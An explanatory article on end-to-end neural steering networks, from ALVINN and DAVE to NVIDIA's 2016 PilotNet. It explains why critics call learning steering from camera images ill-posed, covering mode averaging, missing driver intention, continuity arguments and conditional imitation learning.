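# End-to-end steering networks: why learning to steer from pixels is called ill-posed, and what that means for road safety

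## How a network learns to steer from camera images

An end-to-end steering network is a computer program that turns an image from a car's camera into a steering command. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its designers record people driving rather than write rules for staying on the road, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's steering resembles the drivers'. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University steered a van with such a network in the late 1980s. The chip company NVIDIA brought the idea to wide attention in 2016 with a car that kept its lane on public roads in New Jersey.

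Critics object that the recordings do not determine what the network should do. Of two drivers approaching the same slow car, one may stay behind it and the other may pass, and a program that gives one answer per image cannot match both. Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it lacks a single stable solution, and *DeepDriving* (Chen, Seff and colleagues, 2015) applied the term to steering networks. Critics also say that such networks handle rare situations badly and cannot provide reasons for their steering. The dispute matters more now than it did in 2015 because, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), Tesla's Full Self-Driving has been an end-to-end system since version 12, and the human in the car mostly supervises.

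### Three ways from camera to steering wheel

Chen and colleagues at Princeton University sorted camera-based driving into three approaches. In mediated perception, a system recognises lanes, signs, traffic lights, cars and pedestrians, combines them into a model of the surroundings, and plans from that model. In behaviour reflex, a network maps the current image directly to a control command such as a steering angle. In direct perception, which they proposed as an approach between the other two, a network predicts 13 quantities from the image, including the car's angle to the road and its distances to the lane markings and to the cars ahead, and a short hand-written controller computes the driving commands from them. To steer, the controller takes the car's angle to the road, subtracts the car's offset from the lane centre as a fraction of the road's width, and multiplies the result by a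 coefficient.

Most industrial systems of the time used mediated perception, which could require a lot of engineering. Stanley, the car that won a 2005 race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA (the research agency of the US Department of Defense), had around thirty software modules in six layers, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020). The survey treats "behaviour reflex" and "end-to-end driving" as synonyms, but the use of "end-to-end" has since widened. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies it to any single network that maps sensor observations to actions or planned trajectories, including one that outputs a path for another program to follow. Pomerleau's network and NVIDIA's 2016 network are both behaviour reflex in the strict sense.

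### Learning by copying a driver

Behaviour reflex systems mostly learn by behaviour cloning. While someone drives, a computer stores each camera image with the driver's steering at that moment. The engineers choose a network and a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the driver's actions. An optimisation program then adjusts the network's weights until the loss stops improving. This is supervised learning, because each training example includes the answer. When the answer is a number on a continuous scale, such as an angle, the task is called regression.

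*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists several loss functions that suit behaviour cloning. The one that matters most here is the mean squared error. For N recorded images x with recorded steering commands y, and a network f with weights θ, it is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

If the driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees and the network's output is 13, that image adds the square of the error, 9, to the sum. An output of 16 adds 36. Because doubling the error quadruples the amount added, training mainly reduces large errors. The program uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It goes through the whole training set this way, often dozens of times. Afterwards the engineers check the network on recordings not used in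 training, since a large enough network can memorise its examples.

The formula only compares one steering command with another, with no term for the edge of the road, other traffic, or where the car would be a second later. It also treats the driver's action as correct. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), this assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations directly reveal the correct action for any given state. The critics dispute whether a single camera image is enough to determine the correct action.

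A network can also learn to drive through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and a reward function scores the results. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out that this method needs no human driving data. However, somebody has to write a reward function that captures good driving. Tampuu and colleagues found in 2020 that imitating human drivers was the dominant method for end-to-end driving. They attribute its good results on simple tasks, such as lane following, to the ease of collecting large amounts of human driving data.

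### ALVINN and DAVE

Research on learning to steer from camera images starts with *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. The vehicle was a converted Chevrolet van that carried a video camera, a laser range finder and several computers. Its tiny network had 1,217 inputs feeding 29 intermediate units. The inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a range image of 8 by 32, and one value indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image.

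ALVINN had 45 output units, each representing a different curvature, from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right. The van followed the curvature whose unit had the highest value. During training, the target values peaked at the unit for the correct curvature and tapered to 0.10 over the four units on either side.

Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, because collecting enough real ones looked impractical. The correct curvature for each scene came from the geometry of the artificial road, not from a human driver. On new artificial scenes, the network's output was within two units of the correct answer about 90% of the time. On a real path through a wooded part of the campus, it steered the van for 400 metres at half a metre per second. A conventional vision system at Carnegie Mellon had driven the same course with similar accuracy at twice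 the speed, on a faster computer. That system had taken many months to program and tune, whereas ALVINN trained in half an hour once the road generator existed.

Behaviour cloning in the strict sense began with the follow-up paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, in which Pomerleau stopped using artificial roads and trained the network live on a person's steering. The driver took the van along the test road at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes, while the program added shifted copies of each image to cover off-centre positions. The network could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Each drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or the van reached a difficult intersection.

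In 2003 DARPA funded a project to test whether a network could learn to drive off-road by going directly from sensor input to actuator commands. The result was DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle), a radio-controlled model truck about 50 centimetres long with two cameras. Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004) reports that the hardware cost about $30,000 and the project lasted seven months. People drove the truck by remote control through parks, gardens and building sites. LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a network on 95,000 pairs of frames with a squared-error loss, as they describe in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*.

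DAVE used a convolutional network, as nearly all later steering networks do. In ALVINN, every connection had its own weight. A convolutional layer instead slides a small filter across the image and reuses the same few weights at every position, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere in the image. In an example from Net-Scale Technologies, a filter of 3 by 3 pixels moved across an image of 14 by 14 makes 1,296 connections out of 9 weights. The full DAVE network had over 3 million connections and about 72,000 parameters. A network with fewer parameters to fit needs less training data.

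The DAVE team had its operators drive straight ahead until an obstacle came near, and try to start every turn at about the same distance from it. According to the 2004 report, one aim was to avoid collecting conflicting data, so the people who built these systems knew early on that inconsistent examples would cause trouble.

DAVE could drive between obstacles at about 2 metres per second. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reports that it averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. This was promising enough for DARPA to start a larger research programme on learning robots, but DAVE was far too unreliable for use on roads.

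### The NVIDIA system of 2016

Two of DAVE's builders, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined NVIDIA in February 2015 to try the idea on a full-size car. The system was first called DAVE-2 and later PilotNet. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) recall in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that success was far from assured. One open question was whether video of the road paired with human steering contains enough information to teach a network to steer. Their first experiment tested a simpler task than driving. They mounted three cameras on the bonnet of a car and successfully trained a network to tell which camera had taken a given picture.

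Three cameras side by side behind the windscreen recorded the real road data. The centre camera captured the view the network would later steer from. The engineers paired the off-centre views from the left and right cameras, along with artificially shifted and rotated images, with steering commands that lead back to the middle of the lane. Drivers had instructions to stay attentive but otherwise drive normally. Most of the road data came from central New Jersey, with extra highway driving from four other states. It covered day and night driving in sun, fog, rain and snow. By 28 March 2016, the engineers had collected about 72 hours of data.

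While the cameras ran, a computer read the driver's steering from the car's internal data network. The engineers stored it as curvature, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A bend with a radius of 50 metres has a curvature of 0.02, and a gentler one with a radius of 500 metres has a curvature of 0.002. Curvature describes the path, so the label does not depend on the geometry of a particular car. Left turns are negative and right turns are positive. On a straight road the turning radius is infinite, so a tiny correction from left to right would make r jump from a huge negative number to a huge positive one, while curvature passes smoothly through zero.

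The choice of training frames probably matters more than anything about the network's architecture, though it takes up only a few lines of the 2016 paper. The recordings were labelled with the type of road, the weather, and what the driver was doing, such as staying in a lane, switching lanes or turning. Bojarski and colleagues kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane. From these they took ten frames per second, because a faster rate yields near-duplicates. They also raised the share of frames with curves, to remove a bias towards driving straight.

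When a driver keeps to a lane, there is almost always one sensible curvature, and the shape of the road in the image largely determines it. Changing lanes or turning at a junction depends on a decision that the image does not show. By removing frames of these manoeuvres, the engineers removed most of the cases in which similar images are paired with different steering. The network therefore rarely had to reconcile passing a car with following it. This was sensible for a lane-keeping system, and the engineers disclosed it in the paper, but it left the situations the critics have in mind out of the training set.

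The network has nine layers. The first rescales the image values by a fixed rule. Five convolutional layers follow, three with filters of 5 by 5 pixels and two with filters of 3 by 3. The team chose this arrangement by testing alternatives. Three fully connected layers then reduce the result to a single number, the curvature. The network has about 27 million connections and 250,000 parameters. The designers meant the convolutional layers to detect features of the road and the last three layers to act as a controller, but they acknowledge that the two jobs can't be cleanly separated because training adjusts them together.

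The network learns by behaviour cloning. It computes a curvature from each image, and the program compares this curvature with the driver's command, or with the corrected command if the image has been shifted. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error.

On the road, the network used only the centre camera and ran at 30 frames per second. According to replies to readers under NVIDIA's *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, it computed each steering command from the current frame alone, and the car's standard adaptive cruise control handled the speed. The network therefore had no record of what the car had been doing a second earlier, no information about the destination, and no control over the brakes.

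### What the 98% measured

Bojarski and colleagues tested each network in a simulator before they let it steer a car. The simulator replayed recorded drives from Monmouth County, New Jersey, about three hours and 100 miles in total. After every steering command it calculated where the car would have gone and warped the next video frame to approximate the view from there. When the virtual car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, enough for a person to take the wheel, re-centre the car and switch the system on again. The score, which they called autonomy, was

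$$\text{autonomy}=\left(1-\frac{\text{number of interventions}\times 6\ \text{s}}{\text{elapsed time in s}}\right)\times 100$$

Each intervention counts as six seconds, so ten in 600 seconds give a score of 90%. At 98%, interventions take up 2% of the time, which means one every 300 seconds, or 12 an hour. An intervention is counted only when the virtual car strays more than a metre from the lane centre, so passing uncomfortably close to a parked car doesn't lower the score if the virtual car stays within that metre.

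On real roads, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. It also covered 10 miles of the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway with several lanes each way, without an intervention. The 2016 paper does not report the number of interventions on the Holmdel route, and the 98% can't be converted into one because the road score did not count each intervention as a fixed six seconds. If each one did last six seconds, 98% would mean 12 interventions an hour. If the safety driver usually held the wheel for half a minute, it would mean one every 25 minutes.

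The road score also excluded lane changes and turns from one road to another, manoeuvres the engineers had taken out of the training data. So 98% is a score for lane keeping, on a drive where a person handled every choice of where to go. In their 2020 retrospective, Bojarski and colleagues say that early PilotNet could not plan a route or start a turn, and that a human operator had to step in at intersections.

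The highway run covered only 10 miles (16 kilometres). The retrospective gives an average of about 10 kilometres between interventions for early versions in the centre lane of the same parkway. If interventions came at random at that average rate, roughly one in five runs of this length would pass without any. A system that needed help about every six minutes at 100 kilometres per hour could therefore still complete the run unaided. The result was striking for a network trained on less than a hundred hours of driving, but Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* that the system needed major improvements before it could drive without human intervention.

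### The case for leaving out the intermediate steps

NVIDIA's engineers wanted to remove the need to recognise features that a person had picked out in advance, such as lane markings, guard rails or other cars. They also wanted to avoid writing "if, then, else" rules based on those features.

Bojarski and colleagues' main argument for end-to-end training is that it adjusts every layer to reduce the final steering error. In a modular system, engineers tune the lane detector against a score for lane detection. People choose such scores partly because they are easy to interpret, and a better score does not guarantee better driving. Bojarski and colleagues therefore expected end-to-end training to eventually produce better performance with smaller networks. The 2020 retrospective adds that hand-made interfaces between modules restrict the flow of information. Tampuu and colleagues give the example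 of a hidden car at night whose headlights can reveal it by reflecting off other objects. A perception module that passes on only a list of detected objects drops that clue, while a network trained on the whole image could in principle learn to use it.

Pomerleau had made a more practical case in his work on ALVINN. With the conventional method, a programmer has to decide which features matter for each type of road, write detectors for them, and devise a rule that turns their positions into a steering direction. ALVINN needed about five minutes of driving to learn a new type of road.

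Tampuu and colleagues also describe an advantage of the modular approach, which is that engineers can trace a car's mistake to a module. NVIDIA's team accepted losing this advantage. In the retrospective, they say the loss is unavoidable if a system is to perform well, and they doubt that hand-written rules could ever match a learned system with enough data.

The 2016 tests could not settle that argument, because the team ran no modular system over the same roads. Pomerleau had made such a comparison in 1989, on one path in good weather, and found the two approaches about equally accurate. The 2016 results do bear on a doubt that Chen and colleagues had raised a year earlier, that a steering angle may be too weak a signal to teach a network which parts of an image are relevant. When Bojarski and colleagues fed their network a picture of an unpaved road, its first layers picked out the road's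 outline, although nobody had labelled road edges for it. A picture of a forest with no road produced mostly noise. Two pictures are weak evidence, but the drive to Atlantic Highlands also suggests that a driver's steering is a strong enough signal for learning to keep to a lane. The tests could not show whether it is also enough when the driver has a choice to make, because the engineers had removed frames of those situations before training.

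## Why one image can have several correct steering angles

Chen and colleagues called the direct mapping from image to steering elegant, but expected it to work poorly in traffic. A driver behind a slow car may follow it, pass on the left or pass on the right, so nearly identical images can be paired with very different steering commands. Chen and colleagues argued that this makes the regression ill-posed, and that a model trained on such data will have difficulty selecting a command.

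They also objected that a steering angle is too low-level a decision. A driver thinks of overtaking as one manoeuvre, but in the training data it is several seconds of slight steering to one side and then the other, and nothing marks those frames as parts of one plan. They also doubted that a steering angle is a strong enough teaching signal, and that doubt would remain even if every driver steered identically.

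### Why squared error gives an average

Suppose many drivers come upon the same view. Write o for the observation, here one camera image, and a for the action a driver takes, here a curvature. The average of the drivers' actions is the conditional mean, E[a|o]. The variance, Var(a|o), is the average squared distance of their actions from that mean. A network gives a single output f(o) for the image, so its expected squared error over all these drivers is

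$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(o)-a)^2\mid o\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}(a\mid o)+\bigl(f(o)-\mathbb{E}[a\mid o]\bigr)^2$$

This follows from splitting each error f(o) − a into two differences, f(o) − E[a|o] and E[a|o] − a. Squaring their sum gives the two squares plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the difference between the output and the mean is the same for every driver, and the difference between the mean and a driver's action averages to zero.

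The network's weights affect only the squared distance between the output and the conditional mean. Training can reduce that distance to zero, but it cannot reduce the variance. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derived this split of the error for neural networks in general and warned that the average of several correct values may not be correct itself. A bigger network does not help, because the conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error of any function of the input, as De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2005) note in *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem*.

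The derivation assumes unlimited data, but real training sets hardly ever contain the same frame twice. A large enough network could therefore memorise every recorded action, steering left for one frame and right for an almost identical one. Its steering on a new frame would then depend on which frames happened to be in the training set. Engineers prevent this by limiting the network's complexity, which makes it give similar outputs for similar images. The network then averages the actions recorded for similar frames instead of identical ones.

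Averaging is often what an engineer wants. On an open bend, drivers steer a little differently because one corrects late and another prefers the inside of the lane, and the mean of their steering is probably better than most of the individual commands. Averaging becomes a problem when the correct actions are separated by wrong ones. Such a distribution is called multimodal, and predicting a wrong value between the correct ones is called mode averaging.

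Which case applies cannot be determined from the size of the training loss. Bishop points out that least squares does not distinguish a single bell-shaped cluster from any other distribution with the same mean and variance. A remaining error of 0.0001 may come from drivers wobbling harmlessly around one good line or splitting evenly between two.

### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of a wide road, 20 metres ahead. Half the drivers pass it on the left with a curvature of −0.01 per metre (a turning radius of 100 metres), and half pass it on the right with +0.01. A car that starts parallel to the road and holds a curvature κ for s metres moves sideways by about κs²/2. Over the 20 metres, both groups therefore move about 2 metres to the side, enough to clear the obstacle.

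Suppose half the drivers avoid an obstacle by steering at −0.01 and the other half by steering at +0.01. A network that outputs −0.01 matches half the drivers and misses the others by 0.02, so its average squared error is half of 0.0004, or 0.0002. A network that outputs zero drives straight into the obstacle, but it misses every driver by only 0.01 and so has an error of 0.0001, half that of either safe action.

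An uneven split helps only a little. If 70% of the drivers go left, the conditional mean is −0.004. Over 20 metres, this moves the car 0.8 metres left instead of 2, probably into the obstacle's left edge. The table gives the average squared error and average absolute error (the distance between output and action) of four possible outputs under both splits.

| Output curvature | Sideways movement after 20 m | Squared error, 50/50 | Squared error, 70/30 | Absolute error, 50/50 | Absolute error, 70/30 |
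|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 2 m left | 0.0002 | 0.00012 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| −0.004 | 0.8 m left | 0.000116 | 0.000084 | 0.01 | 0.0084 |
| 0 | none | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| +0.01 | 2 m right | 0.0002 | 0.00028 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

Even when 70% of drivers go left, steering straight at the obstacle has a lower squared error than going left. Following the majority has a lower error than steering straight only when more than three quarters of drivers choose the same side, and even then the mean of the drivers' actions has a lower error than either. If the car has to move 1.5 metres to get past, seven in eight drivers must choose the same side before the mean is safe.

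These calculations assume the curvature stays fixed for 20 metres, but NVIDIA's 2016 network computed a new command 30 times a second. Once the car has drifted slightly left, its view resembles the frames from drivers who were already passing on the left, so the next command may steer more sharply left. In the 70/30 case, that could get the car past the obstacle if the drift starts early enough. With an even split and a car exactly in the middle, the car doesn't drift, so this correction never begins.

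Absolute error, by contrast, is lowest at the median, the value with half the actions on either side. In the 70/30 case the median is −0.01, so training favours the majority's action and the car gets past. With an even split, every curvature from −0.01 to +0.01 has the same absolute error, so training doesn't favour the safe ones. Near an even split, a shift from 51% to 49% in the share of drivers choosing one side moves the median to the other side of the obstacle. The median can also be a bad action. If 45% of drivers go left, 45% go right and 10% drive straight on and brake at the last moment, the median steering command is straight ahead.

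That last case shows that speed matters too. In the example from Chen and colleagues, following the slow car is a correct choice, and its steering command is close to the average of passing left and passing right. If a separate system handles the brakes, as adaptive cruise control did in NVIDIA's car, steering straight just keeps the car in its lane. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) instead trained one network to control both steering and acceleration in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*. Their loss adds the squared steering error to a weighted squared acceleration error. A loss of this form is lowest when each output equals its own mean. If half the drivers brake at 3 metres per second squared and stay in the lane, while the other half keep their speed and steer left with a curvature of −0.01, the means are 1.5 metres per second squared of braking and a curvature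 of −0.005. A car that does this doesn't slow down enough to follow or move over enough to pass.

Predicting a path instead of a steering angle does not remove the problem. Zhao, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning*, describe mode averaging as a limitation of all planners that learn a path by regression. Their comparison on NAVSIM, a benchmark for end-to-end planners, suggests that the effect is moderate on ordinary scenes. Three regression planners scored 83.4 to 84.0 out of 100. Eight planners that assign probabilities to different actions or paths, or generate a path from random noise, scored 80.9 to 89.8, with one scoring below all three regression planners. The systems also differ in sensors and network design, which could also affect their scores, and an average over many scenes is weak evidence about the few in which the correct paths lie far apart.

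### What the image leaves out

Behaviour cloning assumes that the driver's action is a function of the observation, a = g(o). Codevilla and colleagues, who state this assumption explicitly, think it holds well enough for following a lane and explains why imitation works there. At a junction, the action also depends on the driver's internal state h, which includes intentions, goals and prior knowledge, so a = g(o, h). Because the same image can occur with different values of h, the mapping from image to command is no longer a function.

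If h stands for anything that influences the driver but is missing from the network's input, a standard identity divides the drivers' disagreement into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(a\mid o,h)\mid o\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[a\mid o,h]\mid o\bigr)$$

The last term is the disagreement due to differences in h, and giving h to the network as an input would remove it. The middle term is the disagreement that remains among drivers with the same h. Suppose half the drivers at a fork head left with curvatures scattered around −0.01, the other half head right with curvatures around +0.01, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.001. The total variance is 0.000101, and 0.0001 of it, about 99%, comes from the difference in destination.

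The destination is the clearest case of a missing input, because an image of a junction doesn't show where the driver wants to go. Codevilla and colleagues add that resolving the ambiguity some other way would not be enough. A car that turned safely but chose its turns arbitrarily would wander the streets, and its passenger could not direct it.

A single frame leaves out recent history. It does not show how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing, and it does not always show which part of a manoeuvre the car is in. When the car is straddling a lane marking, a driver who is pulling out steers one way and a driver who is moving back in steers the other, although the two images may look much alike. This gives some support to the objection that steering is too low-level a decision. A single-frame network effectively chooses whether to overtake afresh with every image, because it has no memory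 of having started, as a human driver would.

Drivers react partly to things outside the camera's view. With the same view ahead, a driver pulls out if the road behind is empty but stays in the lane if the mirror shows a fast car approaching. Chen and colleagues had this problem with their direct perception system, which used only a forward view and the car's speed. After overtaking, it could not check whether the overtaken car was still alongside. They assumed that their car was always faster than the traffic and added a timer, so that after enough time it would be safe to change lanes. This was reasonable in a game where they controlled the other cars, but on a motorway it would fail as soon as a faster car came up from behind.

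Finally, drivers may make different choices in the same situation. Two people with the same destination, the same view in their mirrors and the same memory of the last ten seconds may disagree about whether to pass a slow lorry, and one person may decide differently on a Monday morning than on a Sunday afternoon. Codevilla and colleagues warn against treating all disagreement as random, because that misses its causes. Still, some of this variation would remain even with extra cameras, earlier frames and a route, and it is the source of ambiguity that better inputs are least likely to resolve.

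### ALVINN at a fork

Codevilla and colleagues support their argument with a remark from a passage on possible extensions in Pomerleau's 1989 ALVINN paper. He wrote that at a fork the network might output "two widely discrepant travel directions", one for each branch. The direction it gave then often oscillated, and the van followed the road inaccurately.

The remark is good evidence that ambiguity was a problem for steering networks from the start, but it describes a different failure from mode averaging. ALVINN had 45 output units for different steering directions, and squared error averages the targets for each unit separately. If half the training examples for a view go left and half go right, the best output has two hills of activity, one on each side, each half the usual height. A slight change in the image can make either hill the higher one, so the steering can jump from one side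 to the other. A network with a single output would have averaged the two angles and steered between the branches.

Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, compared the two designs by training networks on 100 images of a single-lane road and testing them on 66 images from another stretch of it, averaging over four networks for each design. Networks with a single output unit had 59% more steering error than those with a row of 30 units and a hill-shaped target. His explanation was that with one unit, image features that favour a sharp left and features that favour a sharp right cancel out, producing an incorrect command to go straight. He also found the two-peaked output useful as a sign that the van had reached an intersection where a stored map should pick the branch.

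It would be unfair to say that NVIDIA's engineers ignored a known result when they went back to a single output in 2016. The 59% comes from ordinary road following with networks that had only four hidden units, and Pomerleau attributed much of it to the single output, which forced all four units to become near-copies of one left-or-right detector. A network with 250,000 parameters has far more capacity. His point about cancelling cues still applies, but it only matters where an image supports two directions at once, which is rare when a car is keeping to its lane.

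### Which problem is ill-posed

In mathematics, "ill-posed" has a stricter meaning than "badly defined". The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Ill-posed problems* traces the definition to Jacques Hadamard, who set three conditions for a well-posed problem. A solution must exist for all admissible data, be unique, and be stable, meaning that a small enough change in the data changes the solution by as little as one likes. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

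Whether learning to steer is ill-posed depends on which problem one means. Training with squared error searches for the function with the lowest expected error. That function is the conditional mean, so it exists and is unique except on images that never occur, even when demonstrations conflict. In the 50/50 example, the error is lowest only at zero curvature, which takes the car into the obstacle. Chen and colleagues were therefore not quite right to expect a model to have difficulty deciding.

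Recovering the one correct action from an image fails the uniqueness condition when passing on the left and passing on the right are both correct. Recovering what a particular driver did also fails it, because the image does not show the driver's destination or the view in the mirror. The criticism that the problem is ill-posed holds in this sense, and it is serious because a car has to take one specific action rather than an average of the possible ones. If the examples are split evenly between two safe curvatures, even minimizing the absolute error has no unique solution, because every curvature between them gives the same lowest error.

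"Ill-posed" also has a third meaning, which is easy to confuse with the other two. De Vito and colleagues show that learning a function from examples is an inverse problem and in general ill-posed, mainly because the solution need not depend continuously on the data. This is as true of predicting house prices as of steering, and it would be true even if all drivers chose the same angle for each image. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for complicated functions to the loss. This makes the result less sensitive to the particular examples in a small training set. It doesn't determine which side of the obstacle to pass on, and because it favours smooth functions, it may make the steering change more gradually between left and right.

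For problems with infinitely many solutions, Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes a better-suited remedy, which is to choose a reference and take the solution closest to it. The equivalent in driving is a tie-breaking rule such as "pass on the left if that lane is free", and Chen and colleagues' hand-written controller contains one. Another way to get a unique answer is to predict what proportion of drivers take each action given the image. These proportions form a single well-defined distribution, and Bishop proposed that networks should learn this distribution instead of its mean. So the difficulty comes from demanding one action per image from data that contain several, not from using camera images as such.

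### Why a continuous steering rule can hit the obstacle

Suppose every driver left of the centre line passes on the left, and every driver right of it passes on the right. Averaging is then harmless almost everywhere, because only a car in the exact centre has two correct actions. A network trained on these drivers still faces a difficulty, because a standard neural network computes a continuous function, so a very small change in the image produces only a very small change in the steering command.

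As the car's position shifts from left to right across the road, at a fixed distance from the obstacle, the network's command changes from a left turn to a right turn. Because the command changes continuously, it must be zero at some position, where the network steers straight ahead.

Steering straight for a moment need not cause a collision, because later frames could still lead the network to turn the car. The argument is stronger if we follow the car until it draws level with the obstacle. The laws of motion are continuous too, so the car's sideways position at that point changes continuously with its starting position. Since some starting positions take the car to the left of the obstacle and others take it to the right, some position in between must take it into the obstacle.

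Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this with topology in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They also looked for the effect in policies trained by reinforcement learning, which had no conflicting human demonstrations to average. In a simulated task with a stationary obstacle, the continuous policies steered left from the left side of the road, right from the right side, and straight ahead near the centre. In a second task, another vehicle approached from the side, and the car could speed up to go first or slow down to let it pass. In positions between those where speeding up was sensible and those where slowing down was, the continuous policies again chose an intermediate action.

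In another experiment, a mobile robot drove at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from a central position. With a policy that could switch abruptly between two actions, the robot avoided the obstacle from every starting position tested.

Control theorists knew this problem in other forms. *Stability and stabilization* gives the example of a dog trying to reach a cat on the far side of an obstacle. If the dog chooses its direction from its current position alone, there must be a place where the choice flips between left and right. *Instabilities of Robot Motion* uses a robot on an island with a lake and shows that no method of planning routes around the lake can be continuous everywhere. For some pair of start and destination, an arbitrarily small change produces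 a completely different route. Picking a side for every position makes the action unique, but if the side depends on the position, the action is unstable where the two regions meet, which violates Hadamard's third condition.

There are two ways to keep the steering continuous. The car can always pass on the left, so that it never has to switch sides, though Zou and colleagues point out that this can force it onto a much worse path. It can also brake to a halt before reaching the obstacle, as an undecided driver can, because the argument only covers cars that draw level with the obstacle.

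Continuity guarantees that a dangerous starting position exists, but the range of such positions may be tiny. Zou and colleagues found that they made up a minute fraction of all starting positions, on a scale below one centimetre, and that ordinary evaluation from random starts missed them. A designer might reasonably give so rare a failure low priority. In behaviour cloning, however, the dangerous band is likely to be wider, and can make such starts common, because real drivers do not all switch from passing on the left to passing on the right at the same position. If the share who pass on the left falls gradually from all to none across a metre of road, the mean command also changes gradually across that metre, and averaging produces weak commands near the middle.

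### The test in a racing game

Chen and colleagues tried behaviour reflex on an empty track and in traffic, using TORCS, an open-source racing game. They trained a convolutional network to map screenshots directly to steering. On the empty track, they collected over 60,000 images of lane following, and the network followed the lane easily. In traffic, they collected over 80,000 images, with the driver also switching lanes to avoid collisions and overtaking slower cars.

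The network trained in traffic sometimes avoided collisions by turning left or right. But it steered erratically, unlike a normal driver, and often ran into the cars ahead. The training images came from the same track, so an unfamiliar road can't explain these failures.

The ill-posedness argument predicts this contrast between the two settings, but the experiment is weak evidence for a general conclusion. It covers one game and one type of network, and Chen and colleagues describe the driving without counting the collisions. Their own direct perception system drove without collisions, but it had learned from 484,815 images, about six times as many as the behaviour reflex network had for traffic.

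The test also does not show that averaging caused the crashes. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the training data contained a pass on the left, a pass on the right or neither in similar situations, or what the network output just before it hit a car. Pure averaging would tend to produce a smooth drive into the car in front. An erratic path fits better with commands that alternate between left and right from frame to frame, or with a network that had seen too few examples of traffic to steer well at all. Overtaking is also harder than following an empty lane, even for a driver who always does it the same way. A third run, with equally dense traffic and a driver who only ever passed on the left, would have separated these explanations.

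The NVIDIA results from the following year can't supply the missing evidence, because the engineers trained their network only on frames in which the driver was keeping to a lane. The network succeeded at lane keeping, which Chen and colleagues had also found easy.

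## Giving the network the driver's intention, or asking it for something other than steering

NVIDIA's engineers left conflicting examples out of the training data, which works as long as a person handles every turn and lane change. Engineers who want the network to handle those too have to keep the examples. They can then add the driver's intention to the network's input, or train it to produce an output on which drivers disagree less than they do on steering. Either way, the network still produces a single output for each input.

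### Adding a command

Codevilla and colleagues called their remedy conditional imitation learning. It starts from a = g(o, h), where the action depends on the driver's internal state h as well as on the observation o. Nobody can record all of h, but a driver can easily report the part that matters most at a junction. The method therefore adds a command c to the input, such as "turn left at the next intersection". The command depends on h but need not contain all of it. Training then minimises

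$$\sum_{i}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(o_i,c_i),\,a_i\bigr)$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example. With squared error, the best output is E[a|o,c], the average action of drivers who had the same view and the same command.

The simulated version had four commands: follow the road, or turn left, go straight or turn right at the next intersection. During recording, the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel once the intended direction was clear, much like using an indicator. When the network drives, a navigation program or a passenger gives the command.

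Codevilla and colleagues compared two ways of giving a network the driver's intention as a command. In the command-input design, separate modules process the image, the car's speed and the command, and further layers compute steering and acceleration from the combined result. Nothing in this design forces the output to depend on the command. In the branched design, all commands share the layers that process the image and speed, but each command has its own branch of final layers. The command selects which branch computes the output.

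The networks learned from two hours of human driving in one town of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They were tested on 50 journeys of at least a kilometre in that town and 50 in a town not used in training. An infraction was a collision or leaving the lane.

| Network | Journeys completed, training town | Journeys completed, new town | Km between infractions, training town | Km between infractions, new town |
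|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |
| Arrow to the destination | 24% | 30% | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Command as input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Branched | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |

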